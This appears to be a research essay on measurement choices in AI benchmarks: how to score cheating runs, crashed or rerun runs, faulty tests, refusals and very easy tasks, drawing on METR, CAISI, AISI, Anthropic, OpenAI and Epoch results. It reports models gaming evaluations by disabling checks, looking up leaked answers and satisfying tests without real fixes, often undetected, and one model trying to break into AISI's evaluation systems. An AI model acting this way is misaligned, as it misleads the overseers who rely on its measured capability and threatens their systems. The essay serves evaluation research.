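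METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The two larger ones are well outside the range its tasks can measure. The 11.3-hour figure is inside that range, but its accuracy depends on whether reviewers found the cheating and whether cheating should be scored as failure.

The choice also changes how Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 71 hours, Sol's figure would be about six times that of Opus 4.6.

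METR still had to decide whether the model was dangerous, so it considered Sol's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It didn't think Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it met the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put all three GPT-5.6 models below the High threshold, which is lower than Critical.

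The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it has weaknesses. The benchmark scores came from the company whose model was being tested, and a model that cheats on METR's tasks may cheat on other benchmarks too. The trend is even less help, because it can only be used to predict the performance of a model that follows it, and the worry is about a model that doesn't. METR had warned in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that an algorithmic breakthrough or a very large increase in computing power could break the trend. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the Sol post. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says it didn't change its conclusions in response, but it also says readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

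### Cases with smaller effects

Sol is unusual compared with other evaluated models. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured a horizon of about 2 hours 45 minutes when it counted the 14 cheating runs as failures and 3 hours 48 minutes when it counted them as successes. Those runs were only about 4% of the ones checked, but they raised the horizon by 38%. The top of the confidence interval rose more, from about 6 hours to 10.

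The six DeepSeek and Qwen models cheated less and with less success. METR made 1,048 runs with each model and found between 2 and 15 cheating attempts per model, a total of 38 in 6,288 runs. None of the attempts earned a full score, so setting these runs to zero made no difference on any task that requires a full score to pass.

The figures for GPT-5.4 are less certain. Smith's AI-generated news article, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, reported a horizon of 5.7 hours under METR's standard rules and 13 hours with the cheating counted. METR added GPT-5.4 to its results page in April 2026, but the page's text confirms neither number. If both are right, the ratio between them is 2.3, which falls between the ratios for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Sol.

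Outside METR, the most detailed public counts come from CAISI, which searched its old evaluation logs from three benchmarks with a language-model tool and had people confirm the successful cases. Cybench is a set of hacking challenges from past competitions, many of which have published walkthroughs. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix real bugs in open-source software, and the official fixes are already public. In CVE-Bench, a model must attack a server through a specified vulnerability.

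| Evaluator | Model | Benchmark | Amount checked | Successful cheating found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | HCAST and RE-Bench | 385 runs | 14 runs |
| CAISI | GPT-5 | Cybench | 40 tasks | 3 cases of finding the answer online |
| CAISI | o3 | Cybench | 40 tasks | 1 case of finding the answer online |
| CAISI | o3 | SWE-bench Verified | 498 tasks | 2 cases of reading later code |
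| CAISI | o4-mini | SWE-bench Verified | 498 tasks | 5 cases of satisfying the tests without a real fix |

On SWE-bench Verified, the five o4-mini cases account for one percentage point, so it hardly matters how the evaluator scores them. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, so each one accounts for almost 7 points. Five models produced the required effect on the server without using the specified vulnerability, and several of them did so on the same tasks.

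CAISI found that models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. All 14 models in its Cybench logs tried to guess the answer to at least one challenge, and some did so in most of their attempts. None of the guesses was right.

AISI counts attempts to cheat, and it found them in every model it checked in its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and thinks the details of a model's training matter a great deal. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic got a different result when they made versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly. According to CAISI's summary, some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally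 cheated more. Both findings can be true, because a model that rarely looks for a shortcut on a solvable task may look for one when nothing else works.

### Counting cheating as failure

METR's standard treatment is based on the idea that the rules are part of the task. If you hire a programmer to fix a bug and they disable the check that was reporting it, you still have the bug. A benchmark that gives credit for this will overstate how much useful work the model can do. CAISI notes that a loophole also in effect penalises models that follow the instructions more closely. When rule-breaking is common, CAISI suggests building a check for it into the scoring system, so that violations automatically count as failures.

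This argument is good if the goal is to measure honest work, but weaker if the goal is to measure ability, because a model can cheat on a task it could have done honestly.

Anthropic has some direct evidence on how often that happens. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and a model can cheat by finding leaked answers. In March 2026, a month after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran an improved cheating detector over the model's results and corrected two scores, each by a different method, according to the changelog of its *System Card* (2026). For the single-agent score, it marked three newly flagged answers as wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the multi-agent score, the detector flagged 11 problems. Anthropic reran them with the leaks blocked, and the model still got 8 right. That lowered the score from 86.81% to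 86.57%, whereas marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by almost 0.9 points.

The effect on the score is tiny, but the 8 out of 11 is a rare measurement of how often a model that cheated could have succeeded honestly. Counting cheating as failure assumes that this rate is zero. Here it was 73%, although with only 11 problems the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 94%. Web searches may also be a poor guide to long programming tasks, and Anthropic was testing its own model. Even so, it would be a mistake to read Sol's 11.3 hours as the length of task it could manage without cheating.

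A different objection is that the model may not have known the rules. METR believes that the prompts in its scaffold and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often models cheat. CAISI found that its own prompts were unclear. It had never told models that they couldn't look up Cybench answers online. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden them to look up any additional information about the vulnerability, though it considered it reasonable to download the target's source code, as human researchers often do. A reviewer who applied these prompts literally would accept Cybench runs that CAISI considers cheating and reject CVE-Bench runs that it considers legitimate.

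Some models seem to misunderstand the rules. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said that the action was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been an honest mistake. But in some cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then went ahead anyway.

I don't think ambiguity rescues the runs as evidence of ability, since an answer found online is the same answer whatever the prompt said.

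A failure rate measured under one prompt depends on that prompt as well as the model, and clearer instructions might produce a different rate. CAISI has since rewritten its rules and says that its reviewer models now raise fewer false alarms. This shows that the rules are easier to apply, but not that models cheat less under them.

### Discarding the runs

The argument for discarding runs in which the model cheated is that they don't show whether it could have completed the task honestly. Scoring them as either successes or failures would therefore be guessing. CAISI mentions finding and discarding such runs by hand as an option when violations are rare.

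Discarding runs in which a model cheated is harmless when cheating is rare, such as on five tasks out of 498, but so is any other treatment. The choice matters when a model cheats often, and discarding then works worst. Sol is the clearest example, because the runs METR would have had to discard included all the evidence METR had on several of the most useful tasks.

If the evaluator's definition of cheating includes failed attempts, discarding runs can also raise a model's score when it tries to cheat and fails. Suppose a model makes 60 runs, of which 20 are honest successes, 25 are honest failures and 15 are failed attempts to cheat. Its success rate is 33%, but it rises to 44% if the evaluator discards the 15 attempts. This could easily happen, since CAISI found many more attempts to cheat than successful ones. An evaluator who discards runs should at least count failed attempts as failures.

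Replacing the discarded runs, as Anthropic did in its second correction, is better, but it can be hard to close a loophole without changing the task. Cutting off the internet stops a model from looking up answers, but CAISI saw models use the internet mostly to install software, and sometimes to read ordinary documentation. CAISI decided to run coding tests fully offline and to allow software installation and a list of approved sites in cybersecurity tests. After changing a task, an evaluator may have to rerun older models on it to compare them fairly with newer ones.

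### Counting cheating as success

The argument for counting a cheating run as a success is that an evaluator trying to rule out a dangerous ability needs an upper bound on what the model can do. Nobody in this debate thinks such a run shows that the model did the task.

METR used the figure this way for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Even at 3 hours 48 minutes, the model's horizon was far below 20 hours, which METR considered too low for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. METR then made the test stricter by also removing seven tasks that seemed faulty, which raised the horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes. That was still far below 20 hours, so METR didn't need to settle how to treat the 14 runs.

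For Sol, the same method gives a figure of over 270 hours, which is too high to be a useful upper bound. The method also accounts only for uncertainty about cheating runs. A model may fail other runs because a task is broken or because it is deliberately underperforming, so its real ability could be higher than the bound.

Cheating can be a sign of ability, since finding a hole in a test can take skill, but it is often a different skill from the one the task measures. On CVE-Bench, the models that got round the specified vulnerability included GPT-4o, one of the older models in CAISI's logs, so the shortcuts were probably much easier than the tasks.

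In other cases the cheating is more alarming than a success would have been. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity test, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Zero is the correct score for that task, but neither a zero nor a pass would record the attempted break-in, which is the most important thing that happened. Evaluators can report cheating as a separate result, with its own count and a description of what the model did.

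### Cheating that nobody notices

All three treatments apply only to the cheating that reviewers find, so even the strictest published figure may be too high.

Anthropic's corrections show that its first detector missed three of the single-agent BrowseComp answers and three more on another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, where the correction lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. Missed cheating can change a time horizon more than that. Suppose METR's monitor had caught only 70% of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheating instead of 95%. There would then have been 20 cheating runs, six of them undetected. If each of those six affected the time horizon as much as the average detected one, the true figure under METR's standard method would have been about 2 hours 25 minutes, some 20 minutes lower than published.

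The remaining cases of cheating are hard to find. AISI calls its cheating rates lower bounds, even though it checked its monitor against cheating runs that staff had identified by hand. Neither asking models nor reading their reasoning reliably reveals cheating, because models didn't consistently admit to it and often didn't mention it in their reasoning. AISI also has people review transcripts before it publishes any capability result. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results, and an evaluator can't honestly claim much more.

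Publishing transcripts lets other people catch what the evaluator missed. CAISI recounts that when users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents could find information about later versions of the code, they were able to use the benchmark's public logs to check how much this had affected the leaderboard. METR can't publish transcripts for all of its tasks, because some are private and the transcripts would give away the answers.

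A low cheating rate can be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. If Sol's successor has a detected cheating rate close to zero, its three time horizons will be nearly identical, but METR will still need to find out whether the model is cheating undetected.

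## Audits and experiments on failed runs and faulty tasks

Undetected cheating inflates a benchmark score, while crashed servers and broken scoring code usually lower it by failing a model that might have passed. Evaluators reasonably rerun crashed runs and repair or delete broken tasks. But they look for faults mainly where a model has failed, so their corrections tend to raise the score even when some of the failures were real.

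### Giving a model more memory

Anthropic ran a controlled experiment on crashes after its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard. In that benchmark, a model completes tasks by typing commands into a terminal. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the containers, the isolated environments in which the model works.

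Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount but killed it as soon as it used more. The leaderboard's system let containers exceed the amount temporarily, so a run that ended at Anthropic because of a brief jump in memory use might have continued there.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. It reported the most detail on three of the settings.

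| Resources allowed | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Starting point |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | Within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | Up 6 points (p < 0.01) |

Raising the memory limit to three times the recommended amount prevented nearly two-thirds of the errors but had no clear effect on the score. Most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, because the model ran out of memory while pursuing an approach that wouldn't have worked.

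Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the success rate rose by almost 4, so runs that no longer crashed can't explain most of the gain. The model used the extra memory for approaches the limit had ruled out, such as installing large software packages. On one statistics task, some models start by installing the standard Python data-science packages, which uses up a small container's memory before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory.

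So extra memory first made the test more reliable and then made it easier. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit, close enough together that scores at the two levels differ only by noise.

The effect was smaller on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models, but advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the setups match.

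Even the 6-point effect would change a model's time horizon far less than the disputed choice of how to treat GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. If a model's success rate on tasks near its time horizon rose from 50% to 56%, its horizon would be about a third longer, assuming a slope of 0.6.

### When a rerun becomes a second chance

Rerunning a crashed run seems safer than discarding it or counting it as a failure, but it can also bias the results if most crashed runs were already failing.

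Suppose a model makes 100 runs on equally hard tasks and would pass 50 of them if nothing crashed. Six runs crash, and all six would have failed. Counting them as failures gives the correct 50%. Discarding them gives 50 out of 94, or 53%. Restarting them from the beginning also gives about 53%, because three of the six new runs should pass.

Restarting a crashed run is fair if the crash was unrelated to how the run was going. But a stuck model may keep working for hours, which gives the server more time to fail, so restarts may more often give a fresh start to runs that were going badly. Restoring the run from a copy saved just before the crash avoids this problem, since the model has to continue from where it was stuck.

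Choosing runs to repeat because they failed is much worse. If a model passes half its runs and an evaluator repeats one in ten of the failures because they look suspicious, the success rate rises to 52.5% and the time horizon grows by about 12%. If the evaluator repeats every failure, the success rate rises to 75% and the horizon more than triples.

A second attempt can solve problems that the first missed. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the 48 hardest problems. Each run solved six (13%), and together they solved eight (17%).

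Choosing between complete runs has a similar effect. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task version of SWE-bench. The score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. An evaluator could therefore gain several points by repeating the whole benchmark after a disappointing result, finding a plausible technical excuse and keeping the better score.

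METR often has to restart some of its roughly 1,000 runs per model, but it doesn't report how many it restarts or how often restarting changes the result. Restarts can give a model extra attempts at the tasks used to measure it. METR limits this risk by making some fixes on a separate development set.

When evaluators fix a fault after runs have begun, they should rerun the tasks a model passed as well as those it failed. The Center for AI Safety, for example, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it found and fixed problems in its evaluation software during its first large runs. Terminal-Bench now has version numbers that show when reruns are necessary. A change to the first number means evaluators must rerun the models, a change to the second means they only need to regrade old runs, and a change to the third leaves old scores valid.

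Epoch AI had to replace a whole run because GPT-5.2 Pro kept timing out through OpenAI's API. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, staff entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website instead, and the model solved 15 of 48 (31%), up from the previous record of 19%. Staff didn't pick out failures to repeat, so this wasn't a second chance in the sense above. But the website may give a model different tools and limits, which would make the comparison with earlier models less exact.

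### Running out of tokens or time

In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI tells models in advance that they have at most a million tokens, that they must submit an answer once they reach 660,000, and that they score zero if they don't submit one. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch makes a model that passes the token limit submit whatever it has. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says this happens only in unusual cases, such as when a model gets stuck in a loop.

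METR checks after the runs finish whether the token budget was too small, but it is harder to know what to do if it was. If the model didn't know the original limit, letting the unfinished runs continue from where they stopped gives the same result as a larger budget for every run, because the finished runs wouldn't have used the extra tokens. If the model did know the limit, the results may differ, since it may have rushed or skipped checks to stay within it. Starting a fresh run with a larger budget would give the model another attempt as well as more tokens.

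A limit can also affect some models more than others. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, and most leading models rarely or never ran out of time, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and had trouble staying within the maximum length of a single output. The maintainers hadn't switched on a setting that allows longer outputs, which they think might have helped. So at least some of Sonnet 5's failures may be due to the configuration.

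Human attempts also need a budget, and a comparison between AI systems and people should state the budget for each. A person who failed to solve a research problem in eight hours might have solved it in twelve.

It was reasonable for Kwa and colleagues to fill in zeros for GPT-2 because a much stronger model had also scored zero, but that argument works only for weak models. If a technical fault stops a new and stronger model from running, the failures of earlier models don't show how the new one would have performed.

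### Refusals

A model may also fail because it declines to do the task, often when the task resembles hacking or dangerous biology. Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from version 4.0 because of refusals, and refusals are still among the most common errors on the remaining tasks. Removing a task for all models keeps the comparison consistent, but it takes credit away from models that completed it. If the refused tasks mostly involve one subject, removing them also makes the benchmark a weaker test of that subject.

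A refusal is a failure for a customer, but a safety evaluator has to consider that someone may bypass it, or steal the model and train it not to refuse.

For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the final model and a version it calls "railfree". METR doesn't define the term, but it presumably means a version without some of the safeguards that cause refusals. METR also doesn't say which version produced the three time horizons. Running both versions on the same tasks would show how much the safeguards lower the score, though a difference in scores could have causes besides refusals.

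### GPT-5 on 477 of 500 tasks

Some tasks fail on an evaluator's computers no matter which model attempts them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, with 23 of the 500 tasks left out.

GPT-5 therefore passed about 357 of 477 tasks. If the 23 omitted tasks count as failures, its score is 357 out of 500, or about 71.5%. The same calculation works for o3, the earlier OpenAI model in the comparison.

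| Treatment of the 23 tasks | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted, as OpenAI reported | 74.9% | 69.1% |
| Counted as failures | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Counted as successes | 76.1% | 70.5% |

GPT-5's lead over o3 shrinks only slightly, from 5.8 points to 5.5. The omission matters more in a comparison with a model tested on all 500 tasks. If a rival scored 73% on the full set, nobody could tell from the published figures whether it or GPT-5 was better.

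Counting the 23 tasks as failures is probably too harsh, so the 71.5% is best read as a lower bound. OpenAI wrote in one note that the tasks' solutions "did not reliably pass" on its infrastructure, and in another that the tasks could not run there. Either way, the problem was with the test setup and didn't depend on GPT-5's answers. OpenAI also named all 23 tasks, so anyone with a working setup can check them.

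Epoch AI also leaves out 16 tasks, for reasons such as tests that need internet access or required software versions that conflict. It notes that Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then repaired the faulty tasks and used all 500 for later models.

Epoch also calculated that its 16 exclusions could raise a model's score by at most 3.2 points, if the model passed all 484 remaining tasks and would have failed all 16 omitted ones. The real effect is probably much smaller, because at least one model had solved 11 of the 16 on a public leaderboard. For GPT-5 mini, leaving them out changed the leaderboard score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

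### Tests that reject correct fixes

In SWE-bench, the model receives a bug report and the old code, and its fix must pass hidden tests. Those tests came with the original programmer's fix, so they sometimes check details that nobody could infer from the report.

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to filter out faulty tasks. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500. OpenAI reported that the best open-source scaffold, running GPT-4o, scored twice as high on the new set as it had on the original. Some of that gain may come from easier tasks as well as fairer tests.

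Many faults remained after the review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked any problem they found. They judged that 59.4% of the tasks, about 82, had serious faults in the tests or the description.

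In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. For example, one task's tests import a function called get_annotation, which the bug report doesn't mention, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the task didn't describe. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

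The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so progress might have appeared to slow partly because models had few fair tasks left to solve.

Deleting the 82 broken tasks could raise a model's score substantially. A model that scored 80.9% without passing any of them would score about 97% on the other 418. But models do pass some of them, so deletion can remove undeserved passes as well as undeserved failures. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one showed that it remembered the software's release notes. A model that scored 80.9% but passed 31 of the 82 would score about 89% after the deletion.

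This kind of fault makes comparisons with people particularly unfair. The original programmer's fix passes almost by definition, because the tests came with it. If that is treated as a human score of 100%, a test that requires one particular function name lowers only the AI's score. For a fair human baseline, other programmers would get the same bug report and be graded with the same hidden tests.

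### Looking at the tasks a model passed

Auditing only failures pushes scores up because reviewers can find mistakes that lowered the score but not mistakes that raised it. Suppose a model passes 350 of 500 tasks, or 70%. If reviewers check the 150 failures and delete 60 broken tasks, the score rises to 350 out of 440, or 79.5%.

Now suppose they also check the 350 passes and find 40 incomplete fixes that passed because the tests were too weak. Counting those as failures lowers the score to 310 out of 440, or 70.5%. This is close to the original score because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Deleting the 40 tasks would give 77.5%, but would discard evidence that the model's fixes were incomplete.

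OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified audit covered tasks that o3 often failed. That selection suits a search for tests that are too strict, but the audit wasn't designed to find weak tests of this kind. Its 59.4% fault rate therefore shouldn't be applied to the other 362 tasks, but those tasks shouldn't be assumed sound either.

SWE-bench Pro provides better evidence about weak tests. It has 731 public tasks and is harder than SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had recommended it to replace. OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, used an automated filter to examine the tasks and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and as a group they identified 249 as broken.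 OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

The engineers identified weak tests more often than any other problem, in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69). The AI-assisted review found weak tests in 4.1% of tasks.

Models seem to have benefited from some of these faults. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 80.3% is about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. At least 36 of those weren't among the 69 with weak tests, and the model may have passed them by guessing unstated requirements or remembering the original fixes. Even if only 200 tasks were broken, the lower count, it must have passed at least 56 of them.

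An evaluator cannot correct the score from the number of broken tasks alone. The model's score on the sound tasks would be 70% if it passed all 249 broken tasks, but 100% if it passed only 105 of them. The evaluator needs the model's result on each broken task to know whether to correct the score up or down.

OpenAI's engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, so the audit can't show how many faults remain among the other 445. Checking a random sample would help and would take much less work than checking every run. If reviewers examined 100 randomly chosen passes and rejected 10, they could estimate that about 10% of all passes were undeserved, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 18%.

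After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June.

### The corrected FrontierMath

Reviewers who check a random sample may miss faults. When Epoch AI had mathematicians re-review a random sample of FrontierMath problems, they found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, which Epoch released in June, repaired 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total.

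Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores on the corrected version are higher for all models, while the order of the models is similar. Fixing errors in an answer key should have this effect, because a wrong reference answer causes every correct solution to be marked wrong. It rarely helps a model, which would have to make the same mistake as the question's author. Faulty coding tests can either reject correct solutions or accept incorrect ones.

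GPT-5.4 Pro's scores give an idea of the size of the change. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 50% on Tiers 1 to 3, the easier part of the benchmark, and 38% on Tier 4, both on the original version. The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that collects benchmark results, later listed the model at 82.5% and 58.5% on the corrected version.

Removing problems can't explain much of the increase. Epoch removed only 5 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which would raise a score of 50% by about a point at most. On Tier 4, the model went from 18 correct answers out of 48 to 24 out of 41. Deleting seven problems it had failed would have raised its score to only 44%. Most of the increase must come from corrected problems or differences between the two runs. The settings may have changed, so the corrections may not account for all of it.

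Repairing a faulty problem is usually better than deleting it because the benchmark keeps the same subjects and roughly the same difficulty. But repair takes expert time, and it may be impossible if the original question has no clear answer.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

Kwa and colleagues wanted to avoid the bias in benchmarks built from questions that models fail. That bias can be large.

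In HellaSwag, which Rowan Zellers and colleagues published in 2019, the task is to choose the most sensible ending to a short description. They used one language model to write wrong endings and another to detect them. They replaced the endings that were easy to detect with ones the second model missed, then had human reviewers check that people could still find the right answer. People scored above 95% on the finished benchmark, and the best model scored below 50%. This gap is partly a result of selecting questions that were hard for models and easy for people.

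Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions released in 2025, also used models to filter its questions. Contributors had to try their questions on several leading models, and the exam generally excluded those the models could answer. Unlike HellaSwag, the exam wasn't meant to be easy for ordinary people, but models' early scores were low partly because of this filter.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions. It always solves 500, always fails 300, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 200, so its true score is 60%. People also score 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. A benchmark maker runs the model once and keeps only the 400 questions the model gets wrong.

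If the model takes the new benchmark, it will solve about 50 of the 400 questions, or 12.5%, because it failed some of them the first time only through bad luck. People will still score 60%, so they will seem almost five times as good as the model, even though the two are equally good on the full set. If these were tasks with known human times, the model's drop from 60% to 12.5% would make its time horizon about fifteen times shorter at a slope of 0.6.

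The filter also distorts comparisons between models. A second model with the same overall ability but different weaknesses could score 60% on the filtered questions and look much better than the first.

Some early progress on such a benchmark therefore requires no improvement in ability. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, OpenAI reported scores of 5.4% for GPT-4.1, 20.2% for o3 and 24.8% for GPT-5. The later models are also better on many other tests, so most of the increase may well be real. But the filter brought the starting score close to zero, so the increase is a poor measure of how quickly AI is catching up with people.

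Benchmark makers also remove easy tasks after publication. Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from version 4.0 because every current model it considered solved them in all five attempts. Removing so few barely changes a percentage score. A model that had passed 60 of 100 tasks, including those two, would drop from 60% to 59.2% (58 of 98). But even a few very easy tasks can affect the slope of the curve in a time-horizon calculation.

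## Re-analyses that remove very easy tasks

METR wrote the easiest tasks in its suite, which take a person a few seconds, to measure models from before 2023. Current models pass nearly all of them, so they look like obvious candidates for removal. In March 2026, METR tested how much these tasks still affect the newest models' results.

### Why METR wrote tasks that take seconds

METR's first trend lines used only HCAST and RE-Bench. The models that could pass any of those tasks all came out in 2023 or later, which is a short period for fitting a trend. Kwa and colleagues report that nine models from 2023 and 2024 gave a doubling time of about six months, but the 2024 models alone gave about three. In the discussion under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a METR researcher described an even earlier graph, based on models released within six months of each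 other. Extending that line by 12 months gave a time horizon with a 95% interval from 30 minutes to 2 years.

Extending the trend further back meant testing older models on tasks they could pass. SWAA's 66 tasks come from five families: choosing a file, deciding which team should look into an alert, routing a request, completing a word of code, and simple arithmetic. The task writers did not see any model's attempts while writing them. METR staff timed themselves on the tasks with a special web app, because METR's usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt.

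| Model | Success on SWAA | Success on HCAST |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | Not run |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% |

SWAA separates the first three models well but barely distinguishes later ones. Even for GPT-2 the measurement is rough, because some of the tasks are multiple choice with four options. A model that guesses at random gets a quarter of these right, and the formula doesn't correct for this.

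The two task sets also leave a gap in task length, since most SWAA tasks take 2 to 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than 4 minutes. GPT-3.5 passes nearly everything below the gap and nearly nothing above it, so its horizon must fall inside the gap, but the estimate of where depends largely on the shape of the fitted curve. Average success rates also drop sharply across the gap. *How to game the METR plot* objects that a steady decline in success with task length fits only the SWAA tasks well, and that the pattern is quite different beyond a minute.

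### Deleting easy tasks and erasing easy failures

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) includes two tests of how much easy tasks affect recent models' time horizon estimates, and the results seem at first to conflict.

In one, METR dropped all the SWAA tasks and refitted the curves. The horizons moved by less than 10%.

In the other, METR kept every task but changed the results so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is at least as good as the real one on every task, but its 50% horizon was shorter, at 9 hours instead of 12. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

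The second result shows the same effect in real data as the earlier invented example, where extra mistakes on easy tasks flattened the curve and so lengthened the 50% horizon. The published horizons imply that Opus 4.6's slope is about 0.41 per doubling of task length on the real data and roughly 0.65 on the altered data. The steeper curve raises the model's predicted success on a 5-minute task from 95% to 99% and lowers it on a 24-hour task from about 40% to 28%, even though the model's results on long tasks are the same in both datasets.

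The two findings are consistent because the tests affected different sets of tasks. SWAA contains only tasks that take under a minute, but HCAST also has easy tasks, such as looking up a fact on Wikipedia (1 minute) or fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes). Dropping SWAA leaves any failures on those HCAST tasks in the data, while the second test removes them.

The tests also affect the results differently. Dropping SWAA mostly removes passes that the curve already predicted, and all of these together can affect the fit less than a handful of unexpected failures. On the real data, Opus 4.6's curve gives it about a 99.5% chance of passing a 5-second task. The 66 SWAA tasks count as at most 18 stand-alone tasks after METR's family weighting. By a rough calculation, passing all of them would affect the slope about as much as one run in six changing from pass to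 fail on a single 5-minute task.

A third test would be to delete every task under 15 minutes, but METR doesn't report one. The effect is hard to guess because deletion would remove both the failures that flatten the curve and the passes that keep its left end high.

Only Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the comparison, showed a substantial drop in its 50% horizon when METR removed failures on easy tasks. So the problem is fairly new, and it will get worse for stronger models unless METR adds longer tasks.

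### Changing the curve instead

METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its top and bottom can't be fitted separately, as METR (2026) explains in a January post on the limits of the measure. A model that improves on very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens the whole curve.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a re-analysis, argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. METR had considered a more flexible curve but kept the simple one because people can understand it, there are too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters, and its analysis already involves around 300,000 separate fits. The 80% horizon had also begun as an afterthought. Someone from METR gives much the same account in a reply to the re-analysis.

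For the March re-analysis, METR tried about ten alternatives. All of them keep the easy tasks, but most limit how much influence failures on those tasks have.

Each model has its own horizon, but all the models share a single slope, chosen to fit them all at once. A few odd failures by one model can then barely change the steepness of its curve.

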